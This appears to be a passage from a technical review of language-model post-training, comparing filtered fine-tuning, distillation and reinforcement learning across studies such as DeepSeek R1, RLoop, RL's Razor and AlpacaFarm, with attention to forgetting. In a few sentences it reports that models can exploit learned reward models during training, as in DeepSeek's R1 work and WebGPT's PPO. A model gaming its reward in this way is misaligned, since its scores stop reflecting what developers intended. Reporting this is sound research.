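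RRV and colleagues also prepared a model with answers from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model. These answers were less varied than the self-written ones (10.95 against 13.81 on a diversity measure), and the resulting model did worse after reinforcement learning on both pass@1 and pass@64, so answers from a stronger model are not always better to train on. Deliberately varying the answers probably matters more than who writes them, because the paper's STaR baseline also did worse, although the starting model wrote its data too.

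### A stronger teacher

Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is a form of distillation. The teacher can supply solutions to problems that the student never solves. It can also supply a format, as in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), where a stronger model wrote answers in four styles of reasoning. To prepare the student for reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on these answers, a step they called behavioural cloning.

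In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to train another model on software tasks that take hours. They turned large code changes from public repositories into tasks and used the repositories' own unit tests to check the solutions. The teacher, Moonshot AI's large model Kimi K3, attempted the tasks through three different agent programs. The researchers kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every test and fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on them for five epochs. They then trained it with GRPO on 8,000 tasks. The reward was 1 for passing all the tests, plus 0.5 if a language model judged that the agent had done something especially valuable in the second half of its attempt.

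| Success measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Marathoner, basic recipe | Marathoner, full recipe | Kimi K3 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 10.2 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 79.8 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.8 | – | 77.5 | 86.2 |

The basic recipe is filtered fine-tuning followed by GRPO, without the late-stage bonus, the combined multi-repository tasks or the variety of agent programs. It accounts for most of the gain on the two benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested it. Their main results don't include a score after fine-tuning alone, so the gain can't be divided between imitation and reinforcement learning. Increasing the number of reinforcement learning tasks from 1,000 to 8,000 raised scores, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the gain. The student stayed well below its teacher on all three benchmarks.

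Imitating a teacher can also make a model worse. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to reason while listening and speaking, and found that simply cloning a teacher's output left it worse than before. They attribute this to exposure bias, a form of distribution shift in which the student learns to continue the teacher's text but then has to continue its own. They switched to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies a probability for every token. As in DAgger, the demonstrator provides guidance on situations the learner produces.

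### A model already trained by reinforcement learning

Imitation can transfer the results of reinforcement learning from one model to another. DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, largely by reinforcement learning, and then trained smaller models on R1's answers with the supervised loss alone. In DeepSeek's report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these answers scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, while a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

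The result shows that a 32-billion-parameter model did clearly better by imitating a strong reasoner than by discovering the same skills through trial and error. But the answers it imitated existed only because DeepSeek had already trained R1, a far larger model, with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what imitation could have achieved without R1.

Marathoner's data have a similar history. According to third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained its model by supervised fine-tuning, trained nine specialists by reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one model. A "stronger teacher" is often a model trained by reinforcement learning, so a student that has had only supervised training can still learn behavior that a reward shaped in its teacher.

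### What Leike's answer leaves open about FeedME

OpenAI's index didn't list the models that wrote FeedME's samples. When a reader asked Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, he replied, "A mix of previously trained models." He added that probably few if any of the samples came from base models, which have only been pretrained. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained the other models, which could have included RLHF models, models fine-tuned on human text, or earlier FeedME models.

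This matters for the narrow outputs that people noticed in text-davinci-002. Suppose the model began 75% of its answers to some prompt with the same phrase. If the models that wrote the samples used the phrase 60% of the time, and labelers were twice as likely to give a 7 to answers that contained it, the phrase would appear in 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 75% of the selected answers, and FeedME's selection would have strengthened the habit. If the source models already used the phrase 75% of the time and labelers didn't care, the selected answers would also contain it 75% of the time, but FeedME would only have copied the habit, perhaps from a model that had acquired it through RLHF.

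We can't tell these histories apart from text-davinci-002's behaviour alone. The correction that RLHF didn't cause the narrow outputs was therefore right about the model's last training step, but it didn't rule out an effect from RLHF earlier on. To find out, OpenAI would have had to measure how often the source models produced such outputs, or train a second model on randomly chosen samples from the same pool, which is the control Lambert recommends.

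### Pipelines that use both methods

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that filtered fine-tuning can come after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning, and lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) among those trained with it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version over several rounds on its own answers, using a reward model to select them, and added PPO only towards the end. It trained the smaller versions on the largest model's selected answers, so the method was self-training for the largest model and distillation for the others.

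*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek put the stages in a different order for R1. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning with no supervised data. For the final model, it started with a small designed set of examples, which fixed the form of the output and raised performance, and then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It didn't use a neural reward model for these tasks because it had found that models could exploit one during large-scale training. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 600,000 filtered reasoning answers, along with 200,000 other samples to improve writing, role-playing and other general skills, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

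*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows this example and gives reasons for each step. Its first supervised stage included only a few tens of thousands of worked-out reasoning examples, to establish a format. GRPO then developed the reasoning itself, with programs scoring most answers and a language model judging those that no rule could check. Tencent regarded reinforcement learning as too expensive a way to cover a much wider range of questions, so it used the trained model to generate data. The model wrote four answers to each question, and Tencent filtered them in three ways:

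1. The final answer had to pass the same check as in reinforcement learning.
2. A language model rejected reasoning that was repetitive, incoherent or not based on the image.
3. Questions on which the surviving answers agreed got preference, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

About a million answers remained after filtering. Tencent fine-tuned the original pretrained checkpoint on them, together with ordinary short answers, instead of continuing to train the reinforcement learning model that wrote them, because that model's outputs had become narrow. This was meant to transfer the reasoning without the narrowness. In a final round of GRPO, Tencent trained two specialists from the resulting model, one on tasks with graded scores and one on right-or-wrong tasks, and merged their parameters. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the best competing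 model of similar size, but that figure reflects the whole training process and doesn't isolate the effect of restarting from the pretrained checkpoint.

*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the alternation between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in a loop, and compares this with reinforcement learning alone. Each cycle starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning run, scored by correctness. The researchers collect correct answers from several points in the run, because later versions of the model fail on some problems that earlier ones solved. They then discard the trained model, return to the one the run started from, and fine-tune it on the correct answers to hard problems. The next cycle starts from this fine-tuned model.

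| Average over four maths tests | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, before training | 16.8% | 47.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 31.5% | 48.3% |
| RLoop | 34.4% | 55.7% |

The paper's headline gains of 9% in accuracy and over 15% in pass@32 are relative, and the absolute gains are about 3 and 7 percentage points. Every RLoop cycle ends with supervised fine-tuning, which produces the final model. All the answers the model learns to imitate come from reinforcement learning runs, which Zeng and colleagues use to search for good solutions.

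Li and Shi trained a voice agent in stages and observed what changed at each one. After on-policy distillation, filtered fine-tuning corrected habits that token-by-token grading had missed because they showed up only over a whole answer. But the filter favoured brevity everywhere, and the model became worse at questions that required several tool calls in a row. Preference optimisation could improve results on one goal only by worsening them on another. Reinforcement learning with a separate checkable reward for each type of task improved every measure of correctness and raised the completion rate on streaming tasks from 48% to 73%. Any selected dataset can have the same kind of effect as the filter, because the student can lose a quality the source had if the selection rule ignores or penalises it.

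### Distillation in a current frontier pipeline

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest series, describes a pipeline in which reinforcement learning trains the teachers and distillation trains the released model. DeepSeek first made a specialist for each domain, such as maths or coding, by supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Verifiers scored the tasks they could check, and a language model applying written criteria scored the others, in place of a conventional reward model. DeepSeek then trained the final model by on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. The final model writes answers, and training minimises a weighted sum of KL(model‖specialist) over the specialists.

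This last stage imitates demonstrators, with no measure of quality in the update, but its algorithm can come from reinforcement learning. The student samples its own training text, and developers often carry out the update as a policy gradient in which each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 4 = +1.39. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −1.61. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, since estimates from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable.

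### The question that the label answers

Whether a stage of training counts as imitation or reinforcement depends on whether its updates are directed toward reproducing a text or increasing a reward. The distinction can be ambiguous, because the two updates coincide under certain conditions and on-policy distillation combines features of both. Calling a stage imitation also doesn't explain how the imitated text came to have its qualities. In each row of this table, the developer trained on selected answers with the supervised loss.

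| Model | Who wrote the imitated answers | What selected them |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | People and a mix of earlier trained models | Human ratings of 7 out of 7 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | Earlier versions of the same model | Reward model |
| Llama 2 chat, smaller sizes | The 70B model | Reward model |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, retrained checkpoint | A model trained by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint | Answer checks, a language model and agreement between answers |
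| Marathoner, first stage | Kimi K3 | Unit tests |
| RLoop | Successive versions of the model during reinforcement learning | Answer checks |

Models fine-tuned with the same supervised loss may have little in common if their training answers came from different sources. The loss draws a model towards whatever the kept answers contain, including mannerisms, errors and narrowness that the selection rule didn't test for, and possibly traits that no reader would notice in the text. A claim such as "supervised fine-tuning causes less of this behaviour than RLHF" therefore needs to specify whose answers the supervised model copied, because if they came from an RLHF model, the comparison is between two products of RLHF.

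Outsiders often can't find out whose answers a model was trained to imitate. Moonshot names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the training stages of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and DeepSeek describes its teachers in some detail. But developers of the strongest proprietary models rarely disclose how they trained the abilities that others want to reproduce, as Zhang and colleagues complain.

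## Fresh sampling, exploration and forgetting

When a model trains on its own answers, recently written ones can include solutions that the starting model almost never produced. They may also let the model learn a new task with less damage to its other abilities.

### Exploration by sampling

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, to find out what reward they bring. A language model explores through random sampling, which sometimes produces a low-probability answer. The score then shows whether that answer was good.

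Reinforcement learning and supervised training differ in degree in how much they explore. One round of filtering old data involves no exploration, because the answers existed before training began. Repeated rounds explore a little, since each round samples from a changed model. Policy-gradient training resamples at every step or every few steps, but it usually has no other way to encourage exploration, such as a bonus for approaches the model hasn't tried.

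Developers using either method can make sampling more random by raising the temperature. The sampling software divides each token's log probability by this number, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one token has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the alternative's probability to 4.5%. This also makes unlikely mistakes more common.

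### Answers that never appear in the samples

Suppose the only correct answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.001. The chance that it appears at least once in 64 samples is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. In the other 94% of batches, neither method can reinforce it, because the filtered loss sums only over kept answers and the REINFORCE estimate sums only over sampled ones. All 64 samples are then wrong, so filtering has nothing to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero. A method that gives failures negative weights would still make those 64 answers less likely, but the update would not direct the lost probability to the correct answer rather than to other wrong ones.

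More samples help both methods. With 6,400 samples, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 0.6% for an answer with a probability of one in a million.

Resampling has an advantage over drawing one larger batch from the starting model, because training changes the model's probabilities between batches. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, and the model makes each of them independently 1% of the time. A batch of 64 answers then contains a complete solution 0.6% of the time. If the scorer gives partial credit for the first move, 47% of batches contain an answer that earns that credit. Once training has raised the first move's probability to 50%, a batch contains a complete solution 27% of the time. A verifier that rewards only complete solutions gives no credit for the first move alone, but the model may still learn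 that move from easier prompts, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, used GRPO to train a model on questions it had failed in every trial attempt. Training accuracy rose at first and then fell, whereas the model learned steadily from questions it had answered correctly at least once. A program scored the answers, giving 90% of the reward for correctness and 10% for format. Wrong answers to the same question could therefore still receive different scores, and GRPO may have been reinforcing little besides format.

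Discarding such questions in advance also removed roughly half the data and reduced average accuracy over seven tasks from 60.0% to 57.5%. Some of the discarded questions could have become solvable as the model improved, but selecting questions based on the starting model's attempts can't account for this.

### Fresh answers and a fixed reward model

With a verifier, every fresh answer brings new information because a program checks it. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, so scoring more answers adds no information about people's preferences beyond what those comparisons contain. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF should then do better than training the language model directly on the comparisons.

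Under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a language model against it provably gives the same result as fitting the language model directly to people's preferences. A reward model that gives two answers rewards r₁ and r₂ predicts that people prefer the first with log odds of r₁ − r₂. If the developer then maximises expected reward plus entropy, each answer's probability becomes proportional to exp(r), so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is also r₁ − r₂. Every reward model therefore has a matching language model that makes the same predictions about preferences, and the best-fitting reward model matches the best-fitting language model. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, both methods make it 2.7 times as likely as the other.

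The proof assumes that optimisation is exact and that the reward models and language models can express the same set of reward functions. A second theorem extends the result to training with a KL penalty and to DPO, if the language model can represent the best solution.

A third theorem concerns SPIN, a method that treats human-written answers as preferred and the model's own fresh answers as rejected. In a linear version of SPIN, the fresh answers have no effect on average, and the expected update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is because the average of ∇ log π over a model's own answers is zero, which is also why baselines are harmless, so fresh answers change what the model learns only if they have informative scores.

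Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline training when they used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise text. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries, with a gap of about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate across different amounts of data. One round of online training even improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

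They then tested several explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point | The gap remained with the same regularisation on both sides |
| Redundant extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online training still helped when all the compared answers came from one model |
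| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

### Checking may be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires recognising that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the checking rule from a limited set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that satisfy that rule. With direct training, the language model has to learn the more complicated skill from the same comparisons.

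DPO also contains an implied reward model, but it has to express an answer's reward as a sum over tokens. This makes it closer to a prediction, after each token, of how well the answer will turn out, which is much of the information needed to generate a good answer. On held-out comparisons, token-by-token reward models were less accurate than ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same data.

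Further experiments fit the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries selected the best of n summaries almost as well as a reward model of the writer's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The researchers then looked for tasks without this difference in difficulty. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point for two-word summaries. It brought no improvement for ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging a summary by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a model that knew the reference could copy it.

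These tests changed other things besides the difficulty of checking. For example, two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. That objection is weaker for ROUGE-L, where another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it and don't claim to have proved it.

Both sides of the experiment used DPO on pairs, not filtered fine-tuning. But if the explanation is right, the benefit comes from learning a scorer and applying it to new answers, which filtering with a reward model also does. FeedME trained directly on answers that people had rated 7, so it would not have had this benefit.

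### How much a model forgets

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation.

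The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success or failure and had no KL penalty. The language models were trained with GRPO and the robot with a form of REINFORCE. The supervised training was filtered fine-tuning on another model's answers. For maths, DeepSeek's R1 generated the solutions and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem. GPT-4o generated the chemistry answers in the same way.

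Forgetting depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities. For the language models, they measured older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of these abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in maths. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned this way on chemistry.

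### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task to find out what determines forgetting, small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it answers with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

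Forgetting followed the same curve regardless of training method when plotted against KL(base‖tuned), the divergence of the original model from the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The opposite order, KL(tuned‖base), had an R² of 0.93. Changes in the network's weights gave R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in its internal activations gave 0.52 to 0.55.

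For the language models, the fit with KL(base‖tuned) was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The relationship is useful because a developer can measure KL without testing every older ability, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't know what mechanism causes it and haven't tested it on models of frontier size. It also can't hold literally for a model that never makes mistakes, because KL(base‖tuned) is infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to a wrong answer that the base model considered possible.

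### Separating fresh answers from negative feedback

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO uses fresh answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by training Qwen2.5 on the chemistry task with four methods. One was SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares correct and incorrect answers without a reference model.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
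|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is filtered fine-tuning that draws a new batch at every step. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like ordinary supervised training. In this test, which covered only one task and one small model, fresh answers therefore reduced forgetting, and negative feedback made little difference. The methods that used fresh answers also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence.

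### Supervised training on the ideal distribution

If KL divergence determines forgetting, supervised training should cause little forgetting when its target is close to the original model. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest target that is always correct. If the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 for a picture of a 4, and each odd label 0.04, that target gives each even label 0.20, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.22 nats. One of the researchers' ordinary supervised datasets labelled every even digit 0. This target is just as accurate, but its divergence for the same picture is 1.83 nats.

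Supervised training on the ideal labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

The ideal distribution is the original model's distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest rescaled. One complete round of filtering on the original model's answers targets this same distribution, although a simple contrast between the two families would suggest that this procedure does worse.

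### What the theorem assumes

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL(tuned‖base). The proof treats training as expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filtering the model's current distribution and fitting the model to the result. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many possible answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1.
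- The available models form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and they include a perfectly accurate one.
- Each fitting step is exact, or the errors shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

Neural networks don't generally meet the second condition, as the paper acknowledges. The third is also hard to meet, because policy-gradient training usually takes only one or a few small steps on each batch. In the four-answer example, resampling after every step pushes the ratio of C to D above 3 to 1, the ratio in the closest solution. If C eventually took all the probability, the divergence would be 1.90 nats instead of 1.61. Filtered fine-tuning that trains to completion in every round fits the theorem better than ordinary policy-gradient training.

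The theorem and the experiments also use KL divergence in different directions. The theorem is about minimising KL(tuned‖base), while the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(base‖tuned). Both predicted forgetting about equally well in the digit task, but a small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other.

### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, and used programs to score the answers. They then tested it on the other tasks, on competition maths and on two safety benchmarks. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

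| Model and training | IFEval: gain, loss | MMLU: gain, loss | Countdown: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
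| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

The supervised models in the table learned from correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained using REINFORCE without a baseline often learned less than those trained using GRPO, but forgot only slightly more. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on their own correct answers, sampled once before training began. These models still forgot a great deal. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left them less accurate than models trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy was comparable to or higher than with ordinary supervised training. They tested this on two Qwen2.5 models and two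 of the tasks. Sampling once per epoch is much more efficient than sampling at every step.

This result seems to conflict with the one from the digit task, where the starting model's filtered distribution was the ideal target. The samples may have represented that distribution better in the digit task, because ten labels are easy to cover, while a few stored solutions are a tiny fraction of the correct texts a language model could write. Repeated training on those solutions shifts the model towards those particular texts. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

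Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the two orders of KL divergence, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adopts it too. Supervised training has to cover everything in its target, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on part of it, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more. It did in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve moving from an old task to a new one. When both methods had covered 90% of the new task, supervised training had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

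The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one for each task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. Supervised training also took probability from the first curve, reducing its overlap by 0.12. Language models are probably more like the two-curve case, since they already have many separate abilities, but the simulation only illustrates the idea.

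*Retaining by Doing* (ICML 2026) supports the claim in *RL's Razor* that fresh answers reduce forgetting, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model didn't always hold in its experiments. The benefit of fresh answers therefore has better support than the law proposed to explain it.

### Selective updates as another explanation

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on seven kinds of image question, one after another. They measured how far accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 47.5%. ReMax and RLOO are policy-gradient methods that differ from GRPO mainly in their baselines.

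| Training | Average accuracy on the seven tasks | Average fall from peak (points) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.0% | 10.4 | 30.6% |
| ReMax | 53.9% | 3.8 | 35.4% |
| RLOO | 59.6% | 2.1 | 45.1% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 2.3 | 48.3% |

Reinforcement learning forgot less, but ReMax's score shows that not every version preserved general knowledge. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high and learned some tasks better, reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Part of the difference in forgetting could therefore come from how much each method changed the model.

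Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, though training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it several times. Removing written reasoning didn't cause much forgetting either. Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's limited forgetting to selective updates. GRPO leaves the model unchanged when all the answers in a group get the same score, whereas supervised training keeps pushing it towards the reference answer, even when the model already answers the question reliably or has no realistic chance of answering it.

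Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both dispute this work. Chen's group takes it to credit a particular way of estimating advantages, while Shenfeld's group takes it to credit negative examples. Their experiments count against both explanations, because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 uses neither. The experiments are weaker evidence against selective updates, the explanation in the June 2026 version of Lai and colleagues' paper, because REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer is wrong. When the model always answers correctly, the updates from its fresh answers cancel out on average.

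Updates from stored answers don't cancel in this way, because the same texts push the model in the same direction at every pass, even after it has learned the task. Selective updates and fresh sampling may therefore be partly the same explanation. Lai and colleagues haven't directly measured whether the updates that GRPO avoids are the ones that damage older abilities.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised training

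Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which may repair damage done by the fine-tuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a card game in which a model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test of whether the model could apply a changed rule.

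| Accuracy under the changed rule | Best point during supervised training | End of supervised training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

PPO recovered about three-quarters of the performance Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model exceeded its earlier best. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restored an ability that excessive supervised training had damaged. If supervised training continued long enough, PPO could no longer restore that ability. If so, some reported advantages of reinforcement learning depend on how badly the model overfitted during supervised training, and stopping that training earlier might have achieved as much.

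The researchers looked for the cause in the models' weight matrices. Singular value decomposition describes a matrix as a set of directions and how much it stretches each one, called the singular values. Training hardly changed the singular values but rotated the directions. Restoring the original directions for the top 20% of singular values, or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the changed rule. Replacing the directions in the PPO-trained Llama model with those from its supervised stage lowered its accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6%. The same change lowered Qwen's accuracy only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

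This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies of forgetting. It comes from one game with low scores, and Jin and colleagues were still running experiments to support the claim that PPO can repair moderate but not severe overfitting.

### Forgetting what earlier training taught

RLHF can weaken other abilities, as Ouyang and colleagues saw with InstructGPT, and later training can weaken what RLHF taught. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to be safe. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's maths problems with a range of settings. Both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models' KL divergence from their safety-trained versions grew. Helpfulness dropped sharply in every model at around 0.3 nats per token, though larger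 models lost less.

The pattern agrees with *RL's Razor*, although it doesn't show whether KL divergence causes the loss. Sabbaghi and colleagues use KL divergence to change the earlier training instead of the later training. Their method modifies GRPO to maximise the lowest expected reward among all models within a chosen KL distance of the current one. In practice this gives extra weight to low-scoring answers and favours models whose rewards vary little. Models trained this way kept more of their safety behaviour through later supervised training and reinforcement learning. In a separate test, they trained models on maths and then on programming. Models trained on maths with the new method kept 22% higher accuracy on MATH than those trained with ordinary GRPO.

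## Accuracy in controlled comparisons

To compare two methods fairly, researchers start both from the same model and give them the same prompts and source of scores. The methods can still differ in how many answers they sample, how many tokens they train on and how much computing time they use. None of the comparisons below equalises all three.

### Best-of-n against PPO in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. They then used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and, separately, for best-of-64 sampling, in which they had the demonstration-trained model answer each question 64 times and kept the answer the reward model scored highest.

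With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the demonstration-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answer to it 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. A model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model selects among the results afterward. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by demonstration-trained models, with or without best-of-n selection, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily. Also, unlike best-of-n, PPO needs careful tuning. Tuning the number of training passes and the sampling temperature for the baseline, the demonstration-trained model, closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between it and PPO.

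The result is weak evidence about fine-tuning because best-of-64 changed no parameters and used 64 times as much sampling per reply. Testing filtered fine-tuning would have required training a model on the selected answers.

### Six uses of the same human comparisons

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *AlpacaFarm*. They also compared RLHF with a FeedME-style model trained on the same judgements, a comparison missing from the InstructGPT paper. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 instructions with answers, sampled two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and collected a preference for each pair. Every method started from this fine-tuned model and used these preferences.

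Two of the methods used the preferences directly. "Binary FeedME" fine-tuned the model on the preferred answer in each pair. "Binary reward conditioning" trained on both answers, with a token marking which one had won, and requested the winning token at use. Four others used a reward model trained on the preferences:

- PPO maximised the reward with a KL penalty.
- Best-of-1024 selected among the starting model's answers at use.
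- Expert iteration sampled best-of-n answers to new instructions and fine-tuned on them, which is one round of filtered fine-tuning.
- Quark trained only on the top band of scored samples, with a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy. This variant is closer to filtering than to the score-conditioned original.

The researchers also added DPO to the comparison. The table gives the percentage of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred each model's answer to that of text-davinci-003. Crowdworkers supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts for the "people" column, while prompted language models supplied both for the "simulated" column. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

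| Method | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| DPO | – | 46.8 |
| Best-of-1024, at use | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| Starting model | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| Quark, top band only | – | 35.6 |
| Binary reward conditioning | – | 32.4 |

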